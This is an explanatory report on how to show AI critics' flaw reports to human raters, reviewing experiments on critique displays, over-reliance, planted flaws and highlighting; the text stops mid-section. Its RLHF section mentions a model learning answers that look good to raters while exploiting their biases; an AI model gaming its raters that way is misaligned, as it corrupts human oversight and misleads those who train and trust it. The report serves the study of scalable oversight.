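# How to show AI critiques to human raters

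## What does a rater see when an AI points out flaws?

An AI critic is a model that looks for flaws in its own or another AI model's output and reports them to a rater. A rater is a person whom a company or research team pays or asks to grade answers, summaries, translations or code. A critique is the critic's statement, in words, of what is wrong. A flag is a single mark or comment that signals a possible flaw, and a span is the stretch of text or code it is attached to. Designers can show raters the same flag in many ways, and the choice may affect what raters notice and believe.

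### Why people rate AI outputs, and what they miss

Developers use much of this rating to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they sample several outputs from a model, ask raters to rank them, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ranking. They then adjust the first model until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. This process treats errors that raters regularly overlook as good work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that if raters do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but are wrong in ways that exploit their biases.

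Ratings are also used to decide which system is better. Every year the organizers of a large machine translation conference have people score the competing systems, and Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive ESA* that human evaluation ultimately determines where research goes and which systems developers deploy. AI models now do some of the rating, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI still ultimately depends on human judgement, and that humans are becoming its weak link as outputs grow longer and more complex.

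Raters sometimes miss flaws because they lack time or knowledge. An experienced programmer, for example, may never have used the library that a piece of code calls. Style can also make flaws harder to spot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models can state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) showed that assertive wording distorts raters' judgments of errors. Better models do not necessarily make the rater's job easier, because, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues, the remaining errors become rarer and human inspectors are especially prone to miss rare targets.

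AI critiques can help raters because checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. A reviewer who would have missed a bug can often confirm it in a minute once a comment identifies the line. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of help "rater assistance", a term that also covers AI tools that take over parts of the rating task.

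The critic sometimes flags something that is not a flaw (a false flag) or fails to flag a real one (a missed flaw). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists who commented on AI reviews of research papers complained about errors such as misread figures, made-up quotations, and claims that a paper lacked something it explicitly contained. The critic also produces nitpicks, which are true but trivial. They are not strictly false flags, but they still take up the rater's time.

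### The same flaw in six displays

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a museum's notice and asks for a summary. The notice (invented, like the rest of this example) reads: "Open Tuesday to Sunday, 10:00 to 17:00. Last entry 16:15. The top floor is closed until May." The chatbot's summary is: "The museum is open every day from 10:00 to 17:00, with last entry at 16:15." Anyone who trusts it and turns up on a Monday will find the door locked. A critic has caught the error, and the designer of the rating tool could show it in any of these forms:

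| Display | What appears on the rater's screen |
|---|---|
| Colored span | The words "every day" on an orange background |
| Comment in a list | Beside the summary: "The museum is not open every day." |
| Comment with severity | "Major: the museum is not open every day." |
| Comment with confidence | "The museum is not open every day (85% confident)." |
| Comment with evidence | "The museum is not open every day. The notice reads: 'Open Tuesday to Sunday.'" |
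| Comment with a fix | "The museum is not open every day. Change 'every day' to 'Tuesday to Sunday'." |

The colored span shows the rater the right two words, but the rater still has to work out what is wrong with them. The bare comment identifies the problem but not its location, which is trivial to find in one sentence and harder in forty pages. The quotation from the notice could let the rater decide in seconds whether the critique is right, if the quotation is genuine.

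### The parts of a flag

A flag can have up to six parts: a place, a claim, a reason, a severity, a confidence and a fix. Most real displays have only some of them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a code critic built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A chatbot had written a function meant to open files only inside one safe folder. The function checked this by looking at how the file's path began. The critic attached its comment to a quotation of that code (the place). The comment described the check as insecure (the claim) because someone could give another folder a similar name (the reason), and recommended a different function (the fix). It had no severity label or confidence score.

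The place of a flaw is usually a span of text, but some flaws, such as omissions, have no span to mark. The museum summary, for example, also leaves out the closed top floor. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a method in which raters mark the faulty parts of a translation and then score the whole, provides a special tag for omissions. When Saunders and colleagues collected human critiques of summaries, they required people who reported missing content to highlight the passage in the source text that the summary should have covered.

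The claim describes the alleged flaw, and the reason supports the claim. A reason can be an explanation (the critic's own argument) or evidence (a quotation, a search result, or the output of a test). A rater can check evidence independently, but an explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

Severity and confidence are easy to mix up. Severity is how much harm the flaw does if it is real, and confidence is the critic's estimate of how likely the flag is to be right. It is more important to check a possible lethal drug dose flagged with 30% confidence than a misplaced comma flagged with 99%. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) used two severity levels, "minor" for wording that could be better and "major" for errors that change the meaning or make the text less usable. Saunders and colleagues used four, from "minor"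 to "critical", and meant each to be about twice as bad as the one before.

Designers have several ways to get a confidence score out of a model. Saunders and colleagues asked theirs whether a given critique was helpful and computed

Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No))

from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers. Jain and colleagues, whose AI checked facts, ran it 50 times on the same sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format, and took the share of the rest that agreed with the most common verdict. Neither procedure guarantees that the score is calibrated, which would mean that flags marked 70% turn out right seven times in ten.

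### Choices about the whole set

A critic usually produces several flags, so the designer also has to decide how many to show, which to hold back, and how to order the rest. If doubtful flags are held back, the rater sees fewer false ones but misses more real flaws. Saunders and colleagues generated eight critiques for each summary, removed duplicates, and listed the rest by helpfulness score, with the scores visible.

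Designers also choose whether the rater sees the flags from the start or only after forming their own view. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had teachers score instructional videos alone, then showed them an AI's scores and reasons and let them revise.

The flags can also start out inside the rater's answer or outside it. A pre-filled flag is already in the answer form and counts unless the rater removes it. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan pre-filled colored spans, which translators could delete, move or change in severity, and McAleese and colleagues pre-filled comments on code. Saunders and colleagues showed critiques outside the answer, and raters could click a button marked "use" to copy the text into the form for editing. Even if both arrangements show the same words, a flag that the rater ignores counts only when it is pre-filled.

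### How to judge a display

A good display gets raters to accept the real flaws that the critic flagged, reject the false flags, and keep finding flaws that the critic missed. Researchers also measure time, either per output or per flaw found. These measures can move in opposite directions, since a rater who is shown more flaws may spend longer on each text but less time on each flaw. Researchers look at the final rating too, because that is what reaches the model in RLHF, and accepting a serious flag does little good if the rater still gives the output top marks.

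The counts below are invented. Two equally skilled groups of raters read the same set of answers, one without help and the other with a critic's flags. The answers contain 50 real flaws. The critic flagged 40 of them, missed 10, and raised 20 false flags. Neither group reported anything else.

| Invented example | Number | Reported as flaws by raters alone | Reported as flaws by raters with the critic |
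|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws that the critic flagged | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Real flaws that the critic missed | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| False flags | 20 | 2 | 8 |

Precision is the share of flags that point at real flaws, so the critic's precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real flaws that get flagged, so the critic's recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Working alone, the raters reported 31 flaws, of which 29 were real, for a precision of 94% and a recall of 58%. With the critic, they reported 47, of which 39 were real, so their recall rose to 78% and their precision fell to 83%.

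Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than they would alone. Under-reliance is ignoring the AI when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that both are behaviors, not feelings about the AI, so a rater who claims to distrust the critic but accepts its false flags is over-relying. In the table, assisted raters under-relied on the AI when they rejected four real flaws it had flagged. They over-relied on it in two ways. They accepted eight false flags, while unaided raters reported two, and they found three of the flaws the AI missed, while unaided raters found five. The second difference is easy to overlook because it involves no flags. The raters may have assumed that unflagged text had no flaws.

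Studies do not all count over-reliance in the same way, which makes their figures hard to compare.

- *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, defines it simply as accepting incorrect advice. By that count all eight accepted false flags qualify.
- *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) counted only cases where assisted people followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted people got the answer right. Two of the eight might then drop out, since unaided raters also reported two of those places.
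- *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a stricter test within one person: they decide correctly, see wrong advice, and change their mind. This requires a first judgment without the AI.

For pre-filled flags, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls it undercorrection when a person leaves a wrong suggestion in place and overcorrection when they change a correct one.

A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. Shi and colleagues therefore compute human accuracy separately for the items the AI got right and those it got wrong, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) makes the same split. The critic was right at 40 of the 70 places in the table, and there its help raises the raters' accuracy from 60% to 90%. At the 30 places where it was wrong, their accuracy falls from 77% to 50%. The display therefore improves overall accuracy from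 67% to 73% but makes raters worse at catching the critic's mistakes, so whether it succeeds depends on what the raters are there to do.

### Why "raters found more flaws" proves little

All of these calculations require knowing which flaws are real. Without that knowledge, a researcher sees only that raters reported 31 flaws on their own and 47 with the critic, and can't tell that six of the additional 16 are false. A critic that produced only plausible but false critiques could also raise the count, if raters accepted enough of them. Saunders and colleagues noted this problem in their own work, where they had no direct way to tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one.

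Agreement between raters does not show that they are right, because they may all have accepted the same false flag from the AI. Beck and colleagues warn that studies may overstate quality for this reason when they measure it by agreement.

One remedy is for researchers to plant flaws so that they know what there is to find. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record the critique that would expose it. The same people later checked whether other raters had found that flaw, and judged whether the additional critiques were valid. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. To exclude easy bugs, the programmers also had to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

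A planted flaw can also test whether raters still read the text that the AI did not highlight. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan inserted nonsense into some translations and made sure that the AI did not highlight it, so only a rater who was reading the whole text would notice it.

Planted flaws may not resemble the errors models make by themselves. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which inserts contradictions into scientific papers, cautions that odd wording may give them away. McAleese and colleagues had the opposite worry, because their planted bugs were harder for people to catch than natural ones. Real texts also contain mistakes that nobody planted, so a flag that matches no planted flaw may still be correct. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for critics working without human raters, therefore also runs every critic on an untouched copy of each paper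 and checks whether the problems the critic reports there are genuine.

Researchers can also plant mistakes in a critic's output to learn how raters handle them. A planted false flag is one that the researchers know is wrong but present as ordinary AI output. Dong and colleagues did something similar with scores. They replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale, some too harsh and others too generous. The teachers knew that the assistant could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. The researchers excluded planted errors that a teacher could not have detected from the video, which was sensible because accepting a claim that can't be checked is weak evidence about a person's vigilance.

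Instead of planting flaws, researchers can have experts label natural outputs. Jain and colleagues compared their raters' verdicts with "golden" labels from higher-quality raters. For harder material, a right-or-wrong label may be too coarse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that a judge can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason, and they collected solutions in which experts had identified the specific errors. Such labels are expensive, and experts also miss flaws, so recall is always measured against the known flaws only.

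The experts also have to decide what counts as a flaw without consulting the critic under test. Otherwise, its mistakes can end up in the answer key, and raters who copied them will look accurate. Because the person who set their reference scores had read the AI's comments, Dong and colleagues also compared the AI's scores with a second standard. This was the average of the scores that the teachers gave before they saw any AI output, excluding the highest and lowest.

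## Do AI critiques help raters find flaws they would miss?

In the three main experiments that compared raters with and without AI critiques, raters with critiques reported more flaws. Results on deliberately planted flaws suggest that many of the additional flaws were real. All three experiments used AI critics from 2024 or earlier. There is less evidence that critiques help people reach the right verdict on an answer. In newer experiments with other kinds of AI help, people benefited mostly where the AI was right.

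### Summaries with a list of critiques

In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters read a question about a passage and a summary written to answer it. They had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, with no time limit, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. The researchers chose long passages, roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, so that the AI critiques would have a larger effect.

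Raters with help also saw up to eight critiques with their helpfulness scores, highest first, and could copy any of them into their own answers. The critic had to criticize every summary, even one with no flaws.

The summaries came from three sources: the model that also served as the critic, a person doing the task honestly, and the same person deliberately hiding a flaw. Six raters worked on each question. Each saw one of the three summaries, with or without critiques, and none had read the passage before.

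Raters reported about 50% more critiques when they were shown AI critiques. The increase appeared for all three kinds of summary and at every level of severity, but it was largest for minor flaws and missing content. Seeing AI critiques made little difference to the time raters took, apart from about a minute for each additional critique they reported.

| Outcome in the summary experiment | Without critiques | With critiques |
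|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Reported critiques of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The results on planted flaws are the best evidence that the critiques helped. Raters got credit only for finding the planted flaw, so raising more false flags could not have produced this result. The 18-point gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, since each of the two percentages has a standard error of five points.

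The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged nearly the same share of critiques valid with help as without, but raters with help reported more critiques overall. They therefore also reported more invalid ones. The averages imply about 0.4 per summary with help and 0.2 without. The researchers had no such check for the model-written summaries, which are closest to what raters grade in practice, so it is unclear how much of the drop in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 was deserved.

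Most of the critiques that assisted raters submitted came from the list, and they edited only 15.3% of those. They took about as many critiques from the list as unassisted raters wrote themselves. Since the total rose by only half, assisted raters must have written fewer of their own. The list may already have contained what they would have written, or they may have searched less.

### Code reviews with pre-filled comments

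McAleese and colleagues tested a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on harder material. Their raters reviewed code that ChatGPT had written. The raters came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review.

Raters who had the critic's help started from its pre-filled comments, each attached to a quotation from the code. They mostly filtered these comments, keeping some unchanged and deleting others. They less often reworded comments or added their own.

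Other raters then scored the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They judged whether a review was comprehensive, meaning that it missed no clear and severe problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems. To make this easier, the researchers showed them a description of a known bug in the code. Some of these bugs had been planted, and others were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a rater had caught during ordinary work.

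| Who wrote the review | Comprehensive reviews | False flags and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| Critic alone | About as many as rater with critic | Most |
| Rater with critic | More than rater alone | Between the other two |

Adding a human rater therefore made the critic's reviews more precise but not more comprehensive. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, judges preferred the joint review to an unassisted rater's in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred the critic's review to an unassisted rater's in 62.8%, a difference within the margin of error. However, the critic alone did not match the teams' combination of coverage and accuracy at any of the critique lengths the researchers tried.

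McAleese and colleagues also looked at why unassisted raters missed so many bugs. The main reason was that they made fewer comments. Lesser reasons were gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular programming libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs. A critic can help with the first two even if it is no better than a good programmer, because it always writes a full review and has seen most libraries.

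Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". Most were not about code, although the critic was trained on code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again while seeing the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% received similarly poor ratings.

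The 24% and 6% figures have different bases, so they do not establish a fourfold improvement. The 24% refers only to answers that the critic had flagged, and the 6% to "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the whole set, the same share that a second rater found without help. The result does show that the critic could pick out answers worth a second look. It is less clear how much the text of its critiques helped the reviewer, and the experiment did not independently check whether the lower ratings were right.

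OpenAI has since built a different code reviewer, which comments on changes that programmers propose and can search the whole code base and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. Inside OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the newer reviewer's comments. This is evidence that they find many comments worth acting on, but it is weaker than a planted-flaw test because a programmer may accept a mistaken comment and there was no comparison group working without the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

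### Climate answers and the effect of earlier exposure

The third experiment used a critique for each grading criterion instead of a list of flaws. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had people grade short AI answers to questions about climate change. The raters had relevant education and passed an admission test. They scored each answer on four qualities of presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone) and four of content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and the treatment of uncertainty).

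For each quality, GPT-4 wrote a critique saying whether it agreed that the answer did well. If it disagreed about one of the four content qualities, it was instructed to support its objection with a word-for-word quotation from Wikipedia. Raters could therefore see when GPT-4 thought an answer was fine, which the list of critiques in the summary experiment never showed.

To test whether the critiques exposed real problems, Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 examples, each with one specific issue. They counted an issue as detected if at least two of three raters reported it. Raters detected about 23 of the issues (77%) when they saw critiques and 18 (60%) when they didn't. The summary experiment pointed in the same direction, but a difference of five examples could be due to chance.

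The same researchers compared three groups of raters on answers written by GPT-4:

- Raters who had never worked with AI critiques reported the fewest issues.
- Raters who had seen critiques in earlier studies, but had none this time, reported more.
- Raters who had critiques in front of them reported the most.

Bulian and colleagues conclude that people learn from repeated exposure to critiques and then do better even without help. This is plausible because a rater who has read many critiques about missing uncertainty may start to look for it. However, there was no list of known flaws in these answers to check the raters' reports against, so the experienced raters may just have learned to report more flaws, including some that weren't real.

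If raters do learn from seeing AI critiques, then in other experiments a control group that has already seen them will do better than a fresh one, and the measured benefit of help will be too small. This may have happened in the summary experiment, because its raters came from the pool that had judged model-written critiques while the researchers were training the critic.

Raters of the climate answers also said how helpful they found the critiques, and those who found them unhelpful tended to give the answers higher scores. Bulian and colleagues take this as a sign that raters did not follow the critic blindly. But raters who already thought an answer was good might have found any objections to it unhelpful, even correct ones. The researchers acknowledge that a critic may convince raters of issues that do not exist.

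### Do raters also reach better verdicts?

A rater could find more flaws in each of two outputs and still prefer the wrong one, which matters for RLHF because it relies on rankings. The few experiments that measured which output raters chose had less encouraging results than those that counted the flaws they found.

Saunders and colleagues began with such a comparison task. They used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the gains from model-written critiques were small and within the noise. Assistance made the comparisons faster, but measuring any effect on accuracy took so much labeling that the researchers switched to counting critiques.

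McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard of correctness. They gave raters pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, in which one solution had passed the automatic tests and the other had failed. Raters had 20 minutes to identify the correct solution and could not run the code. Seeing one AI critique of each solution did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected that the critic was too weak for the task. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique per solution, and the critics could not spot the bugs.

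Both results suggest that the AI critiques weren't good enough, since human-written critiques did help with comparisons. Better AI critiques might help with the same display.

A newer test had mixed results. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) recruited 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English reading. Working alone, they were less accurate than the AI models, two versions of Qwen2.5. In one condition, they saw two AI answers, with the reasoning behind each, before choosing. In another, they also saw two AI critiques, each comparing the answers and arguing for a verdict.

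| Questions and AI model | Human accuracy with two AI answers | Human accuracy with two answers and two critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English reading, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English reading, larger model | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Accuracy rose in three cases and fell in one. The percentages are consistent with 64 judgments per condition, so the largest change would be five judgments. Wen and colleagues are more optimistic because they compare the accuracy of people who read the AI's critiques with that of the critiques themselves. The people were more accurate in three of the four cases. This result is useful for oversight, but it doesn't show how much the critiques helped, because the same people could also read the two answers.

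Confidence did not track accuracy closely. In mathematics with the smaller model, the critiques raised people's average confidence from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

### What newer experiments change

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave raters other kinds of AI help, such as candidate answers. They are indirect evidence about critiques, because a candidate answer gives raters something to accept rather than a reason for doubt. But they show what can happen when the AI knows more than the person checking it.

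*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used GPT-5-mini and focused on questions where the model was unsure. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong.

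In the larger study by Shi and colleagues, help barely changed overall accuracy but made raters worse at correcting the AI. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. Others saw the task divided into subtasks, most of which the AI had already filled in. The table gives the majority verdicts of three raters.

| Measure in the study by Shi and colleagues | Without help | With help |
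|---|---|---|
| All questions, candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, pre-filled subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong, candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions the AI got wrong, pre-filled subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |

In one task, which resembled flaw-finding, raters had to recognize when an AI agent's plan was unsafe. On detailed unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. Shi and colleagues describe all these differences as observational, so the results do not prove that the help caused the errors.

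An experiment with an older model tested something closer to critiques. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people discuss difficult two-choice questions with a 2023 version of GPT-4, after telling them it was right most of the time. Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. The argument for the answer the AI didn't choose is in effect a critique of its choice, and it supports the correct answer whenever the AI has chosen wrongly. Reading both arguments improved accuracy in exactly those cases, but not overall. This fits the idea that correct critiques are useful, but that raters cannot reliably tell which critiques are correct.

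AI help can also make ratings look better than they are. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled texts on subjective questions, and some of them saw labels suggested by an AI. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels toward the AI's, but did not make them faster. When the researchers graded the AI against the assisted labels, its score for some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who tests a critic against ratings made with that critic's help could overestimate it in the same way.

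Sharing one critique among raters may also narrow the range of their scores. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgment one sees, but one paper is not enough evidence to establish that.

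### Help against no help

The main experiments tested whether critiques help at all by comparing them with no critiques, so they provide little evidence about which display works best. Raters used a separate list for summaries, pre-filled comments for code, and a verdict on each criterion for climate answers. The critics, tasks, raters' expertise and measures of success also differed. Detection rose by 18 points for planted flaws in summaries and by 17 for issues in climate answers, but these similar gains do not mean that the two displays are equally good.

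A few studies have varied what people see. Saunders and colleagues ran small side tests of highlighted quotations and of four critiques against eight. Jain and colleagues gave raters several versions of a fact-checking assistant. *ExCritique* (2026) compared two interfaces for inspecting AI-written explanations, and people identified more faulty examples with the new visual tool than with a baseline tool, even in a short session. Because the whole tool changed, we can't tell which feature made the difference. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers would need to give randomly assigned groups the same critiques of the same outputs and change only how the critiques appear.

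## Should flaws be marked in the text or listed beside it?

No published experiment appears to have compared showing raters the same AI critiques in a list and as marks in the text. The closest tests suggest that linking each comment to its passage saves scrolling and perhaps a little time, but does not help people find more flaws. Colored marks without words helped people catch some planted errors, but professional translators found them distracting. Marks also can't show omissions and other flaws that have no location in the text.

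### Attaching a comment to a passage

To color a span, a program needs to know where it starts and ends. In the museum summary, the words "every day" begin at character 20 and end just before character 29. Language models have no built-in way to point at a character, so designers have to get these positions indirectly. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared three methods:

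- **Tagging:** the model copies the whole text and puts tags around the relevant words.
- **Indexing:** the model gives the start and end positions as numbers.
- **Matching:** the model quotes the relevant words, and a program searches for them in the text.

Indexing worked badly because models are poor at counting characters. The positions they gave often cut words in half or fell outside the text. The other two methods require exact copying, and models tend to correct typos, capitalization and even factual errors as they copy. This is a particular problem for critics, because the text they have to quote contains mistakes. If a critic corrects the museum summary to "Tuesday to Sunday" while quoting it, the search will find nothing.

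A correct quotation can also be ambiguous. If "every day" appears four times in a long answer, the program can't determine which one the critic meant. Semin and colleagues had models indicate which occurrence they were quoting. This raised scores by roughly 30 to 50 points out of 100 on an artificial task built around repeated phrases, but brought no clear benefit on ordinary texts, where repeats are rarer. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) instead stored some of the surrounding text with each quotation, which also helps the program find the passage again after someone edits the document.

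Another option is to have a program compare the original answer with a corrected one and mark the words that changed. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) does this in one version of its system for locating invented content in AI answers.

Even when a critic finds the right problem, it may mark too much or too little text. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models locate unsupported content, a prompted model's marks overlapped with 75% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. But the model's overlong spans had 23 extra words on average, and those that were too short missed 31. A rater can often recover from a misplaced mark if a comment explains the problem, but highlighting alone gives them little information. So when a critic's quotation doesn't match any of the text, it is safer to show the comment without a mark than to highlight a best guess at the passage.

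### Linking a list to the text

Saunders and colleagues ran the most direct test with AI critiques. They retrained their critic to quote supporting text from the summary, the original passage or both. When a rater clicked a critique in the list, the tool highlighted its quotations, and buttons let the rater scroll to them.

The quotations did not change the number of critiques raters found, but saved them a little under a minute. For comparison, raters in another of the team's side tests took about six minutes per summary.

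A much simpler method saved almost as much time. A program highlighted the longest string of characters that the critique and the text had in common. In the museum example, the critique "The museum is not open every day" shares "open every day" with the summary, so the program would mark almost exactly the right words without help from the critic. The researchers reported these results briefly, with no sample size or margin of error, so the difference between the two methods may not mean much.

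This test added links to a list but did not replace the list with comments inside the text. *Embedding User Comments into Long-Form Reading* (Chen, Han and Zhong, 2025) compared those two placements using readers' comments on articles. Each of 24 students read four Chinese articles, each with ten comments and in a different layout. Each article had the same comments, attached to the same sentences, in every layout.

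| Layout | Scrolling actions while reading | Total time (seconds) | Ease of finding comments (1 to 7) | First choice of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List after the article | 36.5 | 374 | 3.5 | 6 students |
| Comment after its sentence | 8.1 | 356 | 5.6 | 7 students |
| Comment between lines | 6.6 | 363 | 4.9 | 4 students |
| Comment in a side panel after a click | 8.3 | 348 | 4.5 | 7 students |

The three layouts that linked comments to sentences greatly reduced scrolling, but the layouts did not differ statistically significantly in total time or in how accurately students answered questions about the article, the comments, and the relationship between them. Most students answered the questions about the article and the relationship correctly in every layout, so an advantage would have been hard to detect with those questions.

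The comments were opinions and explanations, and nobody had to judge whether they were right. The list was also at the bottom of the page, which is less convenient than beside the text, so marking the text would probably have a smaller advantage over a side-by-side list.

Some students liked having the comment right next to the sentence, while others found visible comments distracting when they wanted to read the article first. Hiding comments behind a click avoids this, but students rated that layout as more physically demanding than the list. They also opened comments only 6.5 times per article on average during their first reading, although there were ten comments. Raters who had to click on every flag might also leave some unread.

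In two studies that compared AI comments placed beside or attached to the text with a chat window, the format also affected people's experience more than their performance. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), most people preferred AI notes in the margin to a separate chat, but reading comprehension, time and workload did not differ significantly. Lou and colleagues found that writers made more targeted revisions and felt more in control with AI comments attached to passages than with a chat, but the attached comments took more mental effort.

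A tool can both list flaws and mark them in the text. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a grading tool that shows teaching assistants a student's essay next to a panel of AI-written feedback. Clicking a comment scrolls the essay to the relevant sentences, and clicking a highlighted sentence scrolls the panel to its comments. This seems a sensible default for critiques too, because it keeps the explanation, makes the passage easy to find, and works for comments that don't refer to a specific passage.

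### Colored spans without comments

The most detailed evidence on colored spans comes from translation. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 professional translators for *QE4PE*, working from English into Italian or Dutch. Eighteen helped prepare the highlights or judged the finished translations. The other 24 corrected machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. They edited the text instead of grading it, but like raters, they had to find the flaws first.

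The researchers compared four conditions, with three translators per condition in each language:

- **No highlights.**
- **Human highlights:** words that at least two of three other translators had changed. These served as a best case.
- **Trained highlights:** errors predicted by XCOMET, a model trained on human error annotations.
- **Uncertainty highlights:** words about which the translation model itself had been unsure.

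The highlights distinguished minor from major errors but came with no explanation. The researchers measured the translators' speed beforehand and spread fast and slow ones evenly across the conditions to make the groups comparable.

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, and differences between individual translators affected speed more than the highlights did. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts than in a later task without them, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, some by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that marks in biomedical texts led translators to spend time checking terminology, while many errors in the posts were matters of style that they could fix quickly.

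To test thoroughness, the researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as swapped numbers and wrong acronyms.

| Condition | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | None | 44% |
| Human highlights | 65% | 63% |
| Trained highlights | 62% | 60% |
| Uncertainty highlights | 100% | 60% |

The paper describes this as an improvement of 16–20%, but these are percentage points. In each condition, six translators had 13 errors to correct, or 78 chances in total, so highlights led to roughly 13 to 15 additional corrections. With only six translators per condition, one or two unusually careful people could account for much of the difference.

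The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error and the trained highlights covered 62%, but translators edited no more of the errors with the uncertainty highlights. They left about 40% of the errors unedited despite the marks. One planted error was a missing negation. The uncertainty highlights marked the place in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw them edited it, compared with three of the six who had no highlights. Translators may have looked at the marked words, seen nothing obviously wrong, and moved on.

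Highlights did not reliably improve the finished translations either. When other translators checked a sample of the results, they found these numbers of major errors:

| Condition | Major errors left in Italian | Major errors left in Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Human highlights | 6 | 32 |
| Trained highlights | 28 | 30 |
| Uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |

The human highlights did best in Italian and worst in Dutch, and the uncertainty highlights did the reverse.

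Most translators found the highlights reasonably accurate but not useful. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Even among those with human highlights, only one said they made editing faster and easier. Most also said the highlights had not helped them notice errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results on planted errors suggest they had. Asking raters for their opinion of a display is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they find.

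### Did highlights find errors or provoke edits?

A translator who changes a highlighted word may have recognized an error or may have felt that the highlight called for a change. The Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12–16% with them, while the Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9–11% with them.

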